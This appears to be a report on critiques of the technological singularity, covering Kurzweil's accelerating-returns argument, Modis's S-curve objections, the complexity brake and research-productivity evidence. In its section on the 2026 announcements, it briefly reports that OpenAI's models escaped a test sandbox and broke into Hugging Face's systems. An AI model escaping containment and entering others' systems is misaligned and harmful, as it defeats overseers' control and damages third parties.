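# Outside critiques of singularitarian thought and the alternative frameworks they offer

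## What singularitarians expect and who their outside critics are

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change, usually driven by machine intelligence, becomes too fast or too deep for humans to predict or control. Singularitarians expect one, most of them within this century, and think people should act now to make it go well. Their critics, who agree on little, include mathematicians, historians, economists, philosophers, theologians and many AI researchers.

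### The claims under attack

The idea is older than the computer. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams based a "Law of Acceleration" on the doubling rate of coal extraction. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025), of Georgetown University's Department of Government, recount that he later predicted progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The word "singularity" entered the subject through the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about technology approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race".

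Neither man had a mechanism that involved thinking machines. I. J. Good, a British statistician, supplied one in 1965:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can, and those machines could design better ones again.
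4. An "intelligence explosion" follows, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Steps 1 to 3 are nearly true by definition. Step 4 assumes that each improvement makes possible at least one more of similar worth, which Good did not show. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before 2000.

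Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its popular name in a 1983 magazine piece. He argued that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" (quoted by the mathematician Klainerman, 2026, in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). In physics, the equations for space and time stop giving usable answers at a singularity, and Vinge meant that our models of human affairs would fail in a similar way.

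Vinge's 1993 paper for NASA was more definite. He wrote that superhuman intelligence might arise in a single computer, in a large network, through a close coupling of people and machines, or through biology. He would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. Fisher and Severini find three driving forces in the paper: steady acceleration, an intelligence explosion, and the human desire for competitive advantage. The last was new. Vinge thought superintelligent machines offered such large gains that people would do anything to build them first.

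In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, and he repeated both dates in 2024. He bases these predictions on the law of accelerating returns, the claim that technological progress as a whole grows exponentially because each technology gives way to a faster one. He describes the singularity as a merger of human and machine intelligence, after which intelligence will spread from Earth and reorganise the matter of the universe for computation.

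### Three schools that share a word

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent years working on how to build a safe superintelligence, complained that people were using "singularity" for three different ideas, which he sorted into schools. Kurzweil's accelerating-change school holds that technology advances along smooth, predictable curves. Vinge's event-horizon school holds that nobody can foresee what happens once minds smarter than ours exist. Good's intelligence-explosion school holds that minds able to improve minds will set off a runaway process.

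These claims conflict if taken strictly. Kurzweil extends his curves past the arrival of superhuman intelligence, which Vinge thought impossible. A smooth curve is also hard to reconcile with the sudden upswing Good had in mind.

The division matters for judging criticism because an objection to one school may not apply to the others. If a critic shows that computing hardware is about to level off, that seriously weakens Kurzweil's forecast, but Good's argument may survive because it rests on what one sufficiently capable machine could do, not on a historical trend. If a critic shows that self-improvement runs into diminishing returns, that damages Good's argument, but Kurzweil can still point to the combined progress of many technologies, and Vinge's argument requires only a mind somewhat better than ours, without an explosion. A critic who argues that physical law and economic scarcity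 would still bind a superintelligence, making its world partly predictable, answers Vinge but not the other two. In much of the quarrel between singularitarians and their critics, a good objection to one school is met with a defense of another.

### From a fringe movement to the AI companies

The word "singularitarian" came out of transhumanism, the view that humans should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death. Mark Plus, a member of an optimistic transhumanist circle called the Extropians, coined it in 1991 for anyone who believed in the singularity. Yudkowsky's *Singularitarian Principles* of 2000 added that a singularitarian also thinks the singularity would benefit the world and works to bring it about. Transhumanism and singularitarianism overlap, but a person can want medicine to extend their life without expecting a singularity, or expect machines to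 overtake humanity without wanting to merge with them.

Also in 2000, Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He first wanted to hasten the singularity, but within eight months he was worrying that high intelligence would not automatically bring benevolence, and he turned to making AI friendly. The Rationalist community, the movement around Yudkowsky and the website LessWrong, took up this concern. Its members still expected Good's intelligence explosion but shared little of Kurzweil's optimism.

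For years, most machine-learning researchers did not embrace singularitarian ideas. In a 2017 survey of authors from two large machine-learning conferences, 29% thought the intelligence-explosion argument was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, while 50% thought this unlikely or quite unlikely.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to make the subject respectable with *Superintelligence* (2014). He set aside Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of experts, from which he concluded that human-level machine intelligence was likely by mid-century. Fisher and Severini suspect that the surveys reintroduced the earlier writers' assumptions. People who answer a survey about when human-level AI will arrive tend to take the idea seriously. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters ran, and the response rate in the more recent survey was 31%.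 This is a fair reason to distrust the numbers as a sample of expert opinion, but it does not show that the respondents were wrong or that they got their views from Kurzweil.

Company leaders were less cautious than Bostrom. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2021 of "Moore's Law for everything", extending to technology in general the pattern in which the number of transistors on a chip doubled every couple of years. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, distanced himself from the singularitarian label but still treated exponential growth as beyond doubt.

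### The announcements of 2026

In 2026 several of these leaders began to describe the singularity as already under way. Elon Musk was first. He posted on X in January that we had entered it and that 2026 was its year, according to Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, closed the company's developer conference in May by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity". Hours later he told an interviewer that to him the word means "the era that we're in", according to Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*. He cited as evidence that AI agents and automated coding had begun to work properly and that parts of science and mathematics were speeding up.

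Altman then said on the *Relentless* podcast of 25 July that "we are now in the singularity, this is the moment", as Küstür (2026) reports in *Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi*. He added that AI has moved along an exponential curve with no single tipping point, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*. Four days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI firm, and some coverage combined the two stories. An expert whom Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) cites in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* denied that the break-in proved Altman's claim. That seems right, because an agent's escape from its sandbox is evidence of skill and poor containment, neither of which amounts to runaway self-improvement.

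Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most careful of the four statements. In a lecture at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank in Bangkok on 17 October, he said, "I believe that this year we've gained convincing evidence that it has now begun." *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*, published by Asianet Newsable, reports this statement and his reason for it, a feedback loop in which AI helps researchers make discoveries that make better AI possible.

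Compared with the three schools, these statements are milder than the headlines suggest. Altman describes an exponential without a tipping point, which fits the accelerating change school. Hassabis means a period of history. Clark comes nearest to Good, but he still describes human scientists supervising hundreds or thousands of machine experts. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that in May he put the chance of an AI system training a more powerful successor with no human involved at 30% by 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028. In October he announced the start of something, but the event he had forecast in May had not yet happened.

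All four men lead or helped to found companies that sell AI, and critics quickly called the talk marketing. But commercial interest cannot fully explain it. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips the rest of the industry needs, has dismissed discussion of a singularity as speculation, according to Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI*.

### Who counts as an outside critic

In this report, outside critics are those who do not belong to the transhumanist, singularitarian or Rationalist communities, even if they work on AI. Membership is a better test than opinion because insiders disagree fiercely with each other. Yudkowsky, for example, is as much an insider as anyone, but his call for a halt to the development of advanced AI puts him further from Altman than most outsiders are. Bostrom is also an insider, and he rejects Kurzweil's arguments.

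Émile Torres and François Chollet are borderline cases under this definition of an outside critic. Torres, who with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru has attacked the whole family of transhumanist and longtermist ideas, used to belong to these communities but counts as outside because the definition considers only present membership. Readers may reasonably give Torres extra credit for knowing the material and also watch for the zeal of someone who has broken with old friends. Chollet, who builds AI systems and designs tests for them, argues that an intelligence explosion is implausible. He is outside these communities but works in AI, so anyone who takes "outside" to mean "independent of the AI field" will have to exclude him.

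Theodore Modis is the oddest of the three. His research on complexity supplied much of the data in *The Singularity Is Near*, but he has argued for years that Kurzweil fitted the wrong curve to them. He is outside the movement, but he also favors fitting a single mathematical curve to long-run history, so a critic of that method would have to reject his analysis as well as Kurzweil's.

It is not always clear who belongs to movements that have no formal membership. The definition is still useful because it picks out critics who did not learn the subject's vocabulary and priorities from the people they criticise.

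### Three kinds of objection

Some outside critics say that the singularity will not happen. A recent example is Klainerman, who wrote after OpenAI had released hundreds of machine-written mathematical manuscripts. He accepts that many of the results are correct and that AI systems can now improve parts of their own machinery. One program repeatedly rewrites its own coding agent and tests the changes, and another proposes better algorithms for training the model it runs on. But he argues that people still supply the goals and the framework. He compares this to attempts to create life in the laboratory, where chemists can make many of the components of a cell but cannot make them sustain one another. He also asks what numerical target an optimiser could have followed to arrive at calculus or the theory of evolution.

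The comparison with chemistry is a warning that working parts may not add up to a self-sustaining whole, but it gives little idea of whether these parts will. Klainerman also limits his forecast to "the foreseeable future", which is a weaker claim than "never". He and Clark disagree about what comes next, but their views of the record so far are close, since Clark also grants that AI systems have not yet produced a new paradigm on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

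Other critics say that the singularity would be undesirable even if it went to plan, so better benchmark scores don't answer their objections. Many insiders fear the singularity too, but mostly because it might go wrong. Someone who thinks that ageing, bodily limits and dependence on other people are part of a good life has no reason to want Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines, however safely engineers achieve it. Gebru and Torres object on political grounds and connect the ideal with eugenics and authoritarian government.

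The remaining critics say the singularity is the wrong thing to focus on. John Horgan, a science journalist, complained in 2008 that engineers and scientists should be working on poverty, climate change and nuclear weapons, not on escapist fantasies. Critics can make this objection without predicting anything about machines in 2045, but its strength partly depends on the first objection. Attention to the singularity is plainly a distraction if the event is remote. If it is a few years off, it bears on poverty and nuclear weapons as much as anything does, and the critic has to explain why it should still come second.

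### Transformationalists and skeptics

Fisher and Severini make finer distinctions among people who argue about whether AI will transform society, leaving aside whether the result would be good. Transformationalists think that AI as capable as humans across a wide range of tasks is coming and will change the condition of society. Strong transformationalists, among them Vinge, Kurzweil, Altman and Suleyman, treat this as inevitable. Weak transformationalists such as Bostrom treat it as probable if present trends continue and superintelligence is technically possible.

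Skeptics divide the same way, by how much they think anyone can know. Weak skeptics also forecast the long run but reach a different answer; Modis is the clearest example. Strong skeptics doubt that anyone can make such forecasts reliably. The philosopher Margaret Boden thought predictions so far ahead deserved little attention while current AI faced so many obstacles, and the economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years. The labels can mislead because strong skeptics often claim less than weak ones. Acemoglu, for example, declines to make the kind of long-run forecast that Modis makes.

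On this account, the two camps disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and what shape technological progress takes over the long run. Fisher and Severini hold that no available answer to these questions can be scientifically proven, so technical experts have no special authority over them. This is persuasive for the first two questions but goes too far for the third, because evidence on growth rates and research productivity bears on the shape of progress even if it cannot settle the matter.

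They also point out that believing superintelligence is inevitable helps make it happen. If it is certain to arrive, the only open question is who builds it first, so each company has a reason to hurry. On the podcast where he announced the singularity, Altman called some other companies' visions of the future "quite terrifying" and promised to make sure they did not come about.

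## Exponential growth or S-curves

Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045 depends on extending exponential curves from the past. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis argues that growth under competition instead follows a logistic curve, or S-curve, which climbs steeply, slows after a midpoint and levels off at a ceiling. The early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, and Modis argues that Kurzweil has mistaken one for the other.

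### Two curves that begin alike

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, starts from a rule that biologists use for rabbits breeding in a fenced field. The population grows in proportion both to the number of rabbits already there and to the room left for more. Growth is slow at first because there are few rabbits, fastest in the middle, and slow at the end because there is little room left. The rule leads to this equation:

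N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

The logistic equation for an S-curve is N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0))), where N(t) is the size of the growing quantity at time t and K is its ceiling. At the midpoint, t0, N reaches half of K and grows fastest. The rate r sets how steep the rise is, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Long before the midpoint, the term with e is so large that the 1 added to it hardly matters, and the equation reduces to K × e^(r(t − t0)), which is a plain exponential.

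Suppose K is 100, r is 0.5 a year and t0 is year 20. The table compares this S-curve with its matching exponential and with a second S-curve whose ceiling is ten times as high and whose midpoint is 4.6 years later.

| Year | S-curve, ceiling 100 | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.669 | 0.673 | 0.674 |
| 16 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 13.5 |
| 20 | 50 | 90.9 | 100 |
| 30 | 99.3 | 937 | about 14,800 |

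In year 10 the three values lie within 1% of each other. Measurements of technological progress are rarely that accurate, so a forecaster in that year cannot tell whether the ceiling is 100 or 1,000, or whether there is one at all. Early on, a higher ceiling combined with a later midpoint produces almost the same numbers. By year 16 the exponential is 13.5% above the lower S-curve, and someone with clean data might notice that growth is falling below the exponential. Modis thinks most people would call the difference significant at 15%, which it reaches when the S-curve is at about 13% of its ceiling.

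This weakens confident forecasts on both sides. Kurzweil cannot infer from early data that no ceiling is near, nor can Modis infer where the ceiling is. Modis's own work on world population shows the difficulty. *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006), a review of Kurzweil's book, fits a logistic to twentieth-century figures, and the curve levels off at 9 billion people. The 2012 chapter fits a logistic to the past two thousand years, and that curve levels off around the year 2700 at 1.75 trillion, nearly 200 times as many.

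A rabbit population in an enclosed field stops growing when it reaches the number the field can support, but a new technology can move the limits that held back the old one. Kurzweil's reply to the S-curve objection depends entirely on this difference.

### What would guarantee the next curve

Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve. But under his law of accelerating returns, as Fisher and Severini explain it, each new S-curve is steeper than the last, so together they form an exponential curve. In computing, his best case, electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, then to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and the computing power that a dollar could buy kept rising throughout. Kurzweil extends the pattern back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang.

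Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, doubted that such trends predict anything. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), he asked whether people were playing connect-the-dots with an arbitrary selection of milestones. Kurzweil replied in *One Half of an Argument* (2001), published on the website Edge, that the trends become clearer as he adds more points. He asked whether Lanier really imagined that a calculating device from around 1901 had better price-performance than the devices of 2001. For computing, this is a good answer to the charge of selection, because engineers can measure the machines. But it shows only that performance rose, and performance would also rise throughout an S-curve.

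The mathematics of S-curves doesn't guarantee that another curve will follow, or that a series of them will add up to exponential growth. Suppose a new technology arrives every ten years and each follows an S-curve. If each one adds twice as much as the last, the total grows exponentially. If each adds the same amount, the total grows in a straight line, and if each adds half as much, it levels off. Kurzweil therefore has to explain why the steps should keep getting bigger. His explanation is that people use each generation of tools to build the next. This is plausible, and it has held true in computing for a century, but the effect has to outweigh the growing difficulty of research and any shortage of energy and materials.

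Kurzweil's forecast for computing shows how hard it is to predict when one technology will replace another. By Modis's account, Kurzweil agreed that Moore's law would reach the end of its S-curve before 2020, after which another technology would have to take over. Today's AI still runs on integrated circuits. Computing kept improving, so this does not refute the exponential, but the improvement did not come from the change of technology that the theory led him to expect.

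Modis answers the cascade argument by saying that a succession of S-curves fits inside a larger S-curve, which also saturates. His examples are the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four waves over three centuries, and the spread of Italian railways, which came in three waves. He also expects slow growth between waves. The elements are a weak precedent, though. Their discovery had to saturate because nature contains a fixed number of them, and nobody knows whether possible inventions are limited in the same way.

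Modis used the larger curve to forecast the future of Microsoft Windows. Products should have their longest lives near the middle of the curve and shorter ones towards its end. Windows XP had gone longest without a successor, so he placed it at the center and expected Windows technology to be exhausted by the late 2020s. Windows 10 then went more than six years before Microsoft replaced it in 2021, longer than XP had.

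Other critics extrapolate the acceleration. Kurzweil claimed that the twentieth century's progress would fit into 20 years at the pace of the year 2000, and he expected the same amount again in 14 years, and then in seven. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, an online supplement to one of his books, keeps halving the interval, and in less than three decades a century of change takes place every eight hours. LePoire, in *Potential Economic and Energy Indicators of Inflection in Complexity*, extrapolates from the whole of evolution. Life, humans and civilization began about five billion, five million and five thousand years ago, so the next phase would last five years and the one after it two days, which is too short to develop and test anything.

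These arguments work against a series whose intervals keep shrinking by the same factor, because it packs infinitely many steps into a finite time. But an ordinary exponential has a fixed doubling time and is finite on every date. The word "singularity" adds to the confusion. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, says that in mathematics the word applies when a growth rate goes to infinity. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, denied that he meant this. His metaphor was a black hole's event horizon, where densities are finite but it is hard to see past the edge. To refute him, a critic therefore has to show that very fast finite growth will stall before that point, not just that infinite growth is absurd.

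### The chart of milestones

Early in *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil plots major events in the history of life and technology. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, with each step a factor of ten. The points fall close to a straight line running down towards the present, which Kurzweil takes as evidence that evolution and technology have been speeding up for billions of years.

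The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil had selected events to fit the line. Kevin Kelly, who writes the online book The Technium, made the subtler objection that the chart's axis always points to the present. If someone lists events from a million, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, the gaps between them are 900,000, 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which form a straight line heading for today. A monk in the year 1000 who chose past events spaced in the same proportions would have drawn the same line heading for the year 1000.

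Kurzweil answered the charge that he had chosen milestones selectively by plotting 15 lists that he said came from independent sources, and they showed the same trend. Modis's review traces the data to two of his own articles. He had collected 14 lists. One, from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, had no dates, so Modis added them himself. Another consisted of Modis's own guesses, and a third was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted on the internet. Kurzweil's 15th list was Modis's average of 13 of the others.

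Modis later counted twelve of the lists as independent, which would still be enough to show that Kurzweil did not invent the trend by choosing the events himself. Kelly's objection still applies, because everyone who compiled a list was looking back from roughly the same date and would tend to remember recent events in more detail.

Modis admitted in 2012 that his list of milestones has the same problem. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on it because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of either. He wrote that fading memory alone could explain why the milestones crowd together, in which case there might be no acceleration at all. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that people remember the most important events, and that his forecasts depend mostly on milestones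 since the Renaissance, which are too recent for people to have forgotten any. This addresses forgotten events, but it doesn't show that people judge the importance of new ones correctly.

Modis's criticism of Kurzweil's curve-fitting is stronger. Kurzweil printed a correlation measure, R², beside his exponentials to show their quality. Modis pointed out that a nearly flat line and a steep one can correlate perfectly, so a high R² does not show that a curve fits. By a stricter measure of error, a logistic curve fitted the past growth of the American economy about three times better than an exponential did.

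### The missing "knee"

Kurzweil wrote that we are approaching the "knee" of the curve, the stage at which an exponential becomes explosive. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and Modis both objected that exponentials have no knee. An exponential grows by the same percentage in every period, so no moment on it marks a shift to explosive growth. When Modis drew the same exponential at four vertical scales, the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7.

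Modis had shown that there is no real knee, or point at which growth becomes explosive, but he still used apparent knees to estimate the ceiling. In 2006 he picked the point at which world population, American oil production and Moore's law each began to seem explosive, and found that it lay between 3% and 28% of the final or expected ceiling. He concluded that growth after a knee can never exceed a factor of 100. Kurzweil's trend for supercomputers reaches about 6 × 10^23 operations a second in 2045, so Modis put the absolute limit below 10^25, whereas Kurzweil put it at 10^50.

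The knee of a growth curve cannot be used to estimate its ceiling, because the knee moves with the scale of the graph. Modis already had a ceiling in mind for each of his three examples, but nobody has one for computing. He also chose the knees by eye, and for world population he offered two, 300 years apart, at 8% and 28% of the ceiling.

### The forecasts and the record

Some of Modis's predictions can now be checked. In 2012 he wrote that the internet rush was over for the time being. He said use had reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72% of the population, and would not rise much above 67% in the European Union. Today roughly 92% of Americans use the internet. Modis had allowed that a new S-curve might begin after about a decade of slow growth worldwide, and smartphones arguably started one. But if a later technology can raise the ceiling, that supports Kurzweil's argument.

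For his better-known test, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) combined thirteen lists of milestones into one of 28, from the Big Bang to the internet. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. He assumed that all 28 were equally important, so the shorter the gap after a milestone, the more change it must have brought. He fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to the results and chose the logistic, partly because it fitted better and partly from common sense. By 2012 he was calling the quality of the fit a weak argument and relying on what each curve predicted.

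Modis's exponential curve put the next five milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with infinite change soon after 2022. His logistic curve put the next two in 2033 and 2078. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024), which grew out of a September 2021 talk, reports that none of the five had appeared. That is good evidence against Modis's exponential, but it is weaker evidence against Kurzweil than Modis suggests, because Kurzweil never forecast those five dates and does not expect the singularity until 2045.

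The same paper gives a theoretical reason for expecting a slowdown. When someone pours cream into coffee, the mixture is simple to describe at the start and at the end, once it has blended, but is most complex in between, while the cream is swirling. Modis argues that human society follows the same course and is now near the middle. But he treats the cup of coffee as a closed system, while the Earth receives constant energy from the sun, and he grants that his equation linking complexity to entropy, or disorder, does not always hold.

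In his 2025 paper, Modis counts the emergence of AI as a milestone comparable to the internet and dates it to 2023. That is fourteen years after the first milestone predicted by the exponential curve and ten years before the first predicted by the logistic, so neither curve predicted it well. On his revised list, which starts with the domestication of fire, the last five gaps between milestones are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. The gaps are no longer shrinking as sharply as they did, which gives Modis some support, but they have not yet begun to lengthen. His fitted curve puts the next milestones in about 2050, 2085 and 2142, so the longer gaps that would confirm his theory are still to come.

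The result also depends heavily on who chooses the milestones. Of the four main lists behind the 2025 paper, Modis co-wrote one and ChatGPT supplied another, which he checked and edited. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, describes the newest milestone as "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media", although in 2012 he used Facebook as an example of something that seems important only because it is recent. One historian might reasonably treat AI as a late result of the transistor rather than a milestone, while another might count deep learning and chatbots as separate milestones.

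Altman and Clark both say that the singularity began in 2026. If Modis accepted that as a fifteenth milestone, the gap after the fourteenth would be three years, and his formula would assign AI more than nine times as much change as his curve allows. If he rejected it, his forecast would be unaffected until about 2050. His method can decide between the two only by asking people what they think is important.

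The milestone dates also don't settle which curve to draw through them. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes that Modis's milestones can be read either as the first half of a logistic curve or as a sequence that ends in a singularity. *Tickling the Dragon’s Tail of Complexity* offers a third possibility, that change has been accelerating faster than exponentially but that this acceleration will end, as it did for world population in the mid-1960s. In his 2026 paper, Modis calls his own method a heuristic and leaves open whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse.

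## Whether research gets harder faster than machines get better at it

A singularity could fail to arrive even if progress is not near any limit, because each discovery may take more work than the one before. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves argued this in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011, and Kurzweil replied there a week later. Since then, economists have measured how much research effort progress requires, and AI researchers have modelled what would happen if machines did the research.

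### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves (2011), in *The Singularity Isn’t Near*, granted that a singularity might occur one day but expected it to be "a very long time coming". With AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* as a guide, their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Human-level AI needs much better software, which faster hardware will not supply.
2. Engineers could get the software from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, by copying brains, or by building something equivalent from scratch.
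3. All of this depends on first understanding the foundations of human cognition, and science has barely begun to do so.
4. To understand them by 2045, neuroscience would have to speed up enormously.
5. Neuroscience is more likely to slow down, because natural systems get harder to understand as we learn more about them.

Step 5 is the complexity brake, in which scientists need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories as they go deeper into a natural system. Allen and Greaves wrote that evolution and experience have refined each of the brain's circuits individually, unlike a computer's billions of identical transistors, and that researchers find more variation the closer they look.

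Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* reports the neuroscientist Christof Koch's estimate that working out the possible interactions among 2 million components would take some 10 million years, even with computers improving at the pace of Moore's law. Two million is roughly the number of neurons he assigned to the visual cortex. The estimate assumes that every component can interact with any group of others. If the brain instead consists of modules with few links between them, there are far fewer combinations to work out.

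Science also sometimes gets simpler. *The Complexity Brake*, an economist's blog post, extends the idea to cancer and macroeconomics. One commenter objects that the world looked hopelessly complex before Newton, and another answers that Newton uncovered complexity nobody had known about. Both can be right, since a new theory can make old problems easy while raising harder ones.

Step 3 has held up worst, because engineers built today's language models by training large networks on text, without a detailed theory of human cognition. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, had objected from the transhumanist side that people can scan and simulate systems they do not understand. Language models came from a different method, but they bear out his general point that engineers can build capable systems before anyone can explain how they work. Allen and Greaves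 could still argue that these systems fall short of the human mind and that the missing parts will require a scientific understanding of cognition, but not that this understanding must come before any broad progress in software.

### Kurzweil's reply

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near* and had cited only an essay from 2001. He then addressed the objections one at a time.

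Allen and Greaves wrote that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law. Kurzweil replied that most scientific laws describe the combined effect of many small events. Nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, yet thermodynamics predicts the behavior of the gas very precisely. Similarly, he argued, individual research projects are unpredictable, but the price and capacity of computing follow a steady course. The analogy explains how disorderly work can produce a smooth trend. It does not show that the trend will last, because researchers may well use up the easy discoveries first, and nothing comparable happens in a gas.

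Kurzweil answered the remark that such laws "work until they don't" as he usually answers the S-curve objection, by saying that a new technology takes over when an old one reaches its limits. He added that researchers look harder for a successor as those limits approach, though looking harder does not guarantee that they will find one.

Kurzweil's best argument was that the brain's design is simpler than its number of connections suggests. If every circuit had its own design, he wrote, describing them all would take hundreds of trillions of bytes. But the genome contains the design, and he estimated that it holds only tens of millions of bytes of relevant information. He concluded that the brain's 100 trillion or so connections must come from repetition, including about a billion similar pattern-recognising units in the cortex. He allowed that experience adds a great deal of information,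 but said that AI systems can learn too.

This answers the claim that evolution designed each circuit separately, but it limits only the length of the recipe, and a short recipe can be very hard to discover or understand. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post that quotes both men at length, also warns against judging the complexity of the cerebrum by the more repetitive cerebellum.

Kurzweil denied that he wanted to simulate a whole brain without understanding it. He wanted researchers to learn how types of neurons and modules work, then use the same methods in AI. So he defended the singularity by arguing that we can understand enough of the brain, whereas Cannon argued that we don't need to.

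### How fast ideas get harder to find

In 2011, neither side had a good measure of whether research was slowing. The physicist Jonathan Huebner had tried to provide one in 2005 by counting important innovations per year and dividing them by world population. He found that the rate had peaked in the nineteenth century. American patents per head seemed to show a similar pattern, peaking around 1915. He concluded that technology had already reached about 85% of its limit.

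Patents are a weak measure of invention. A patent count gives a trivial improvement the same weight as the transistor, and it depends on law, fees and company strategy. American patents per head have since risen above their 1915 level, so either the decline reversed or patents never measured what Huebner wanted to measure. His list of innovations has the same problem as Modis's milestones, because historians decide what is important. He also divides innovations by world population, though most people do no research, so his ratio could fall while the total rose.

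*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) uses a better method, comparing the growth of an output with the research effort behind it. Research productivity in the American economy fell by half about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort in that time to keep growing at the same rate. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) cites the paper's finding that research productivity for computer chips fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued over that period because companies spent far more on research.

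Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easiest fish first. In medicine, regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

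This is strong evidence that research gets harder, but it does not yet refute Good's argument, because his ultraintelligent machines would also add to the research effort.

### The condition for an explosion

A simple equation separates the two effects:

dA/dt = c A^p R^q

Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort, and dA/dt is how fast technology improves. The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent p measures how existing technology affects the next discovery. If p is below 1, keeping the same percentage growth takes more and more effort. The exponent q measures how much extra effort helps, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate work or get in one another's way.

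If the number of researchers stays fixed, technology grows to infinity in finite time only if p is greater than 1. If machines do all the research and R grows in proportion to A, the right-hand side becomes proportional to A^(p + q). Technology then grows to infinity in finite time if p + q is greater than 1, exponentially if it equals 1, and more slowly than exponentially if it is less than 1.

The differences soon become enormous. The table shows how long A takes to multiply if it starts at 1 and initially grows at one unit a year.

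| p + q | Tenfold | Thousandfold | Millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.4 years | 1.94 years | 1.998 years |
| 1 | 2.3 years | 6.9 years | 13.8 years |
| 0.5 | 4.3 years | 61 years | 1,998 years |

For a runaway explosion, Good has to assume that the sum stays above 1 through many generations of machines. Allen and Greaves have to assume either that research gets harder fast enough to cancel the machines' growing effort, or that p falls as science advances. They could also argue that R won't grow in proportion to A, because machines still lack the kind of intelligence that research needs.

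The figures from Bloom and his colleagues can be used here, though they come from human research. When technology grows at a steady rate, the sum is above 1 if technology doubles more often than the research effort needed to sustain it. Over 43 years, research effort on chips rose eighteen-fold, or about four doublings, while transistor numbers, doubling every two years, doubled more than twenty times. If chip research is a fair guide and each doubling of A also doubles the machine research force, growth runs away.

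In the American economy as a whole, research has become harder faster than technology has improved. Research effort had to double every 13 years to sustain growth, but technology improving at 2% a year takes 35 years to double. If machines' research effort grew only as fast as technology in general, it would fall steadily further behind the effort required.

So the eighteen-fold fall in chip research productivity, which Thorstad presents as evidence against the singularity, supports Good's argument once machines supply the labor, provided that their research output grows in proportion to their transistor count. A chip with twice as many transistors does not obviously do twice as much research, though. AI software may also be harder to improve than either chips or the wider economy, and nobody knows which productivity figure applies to it.

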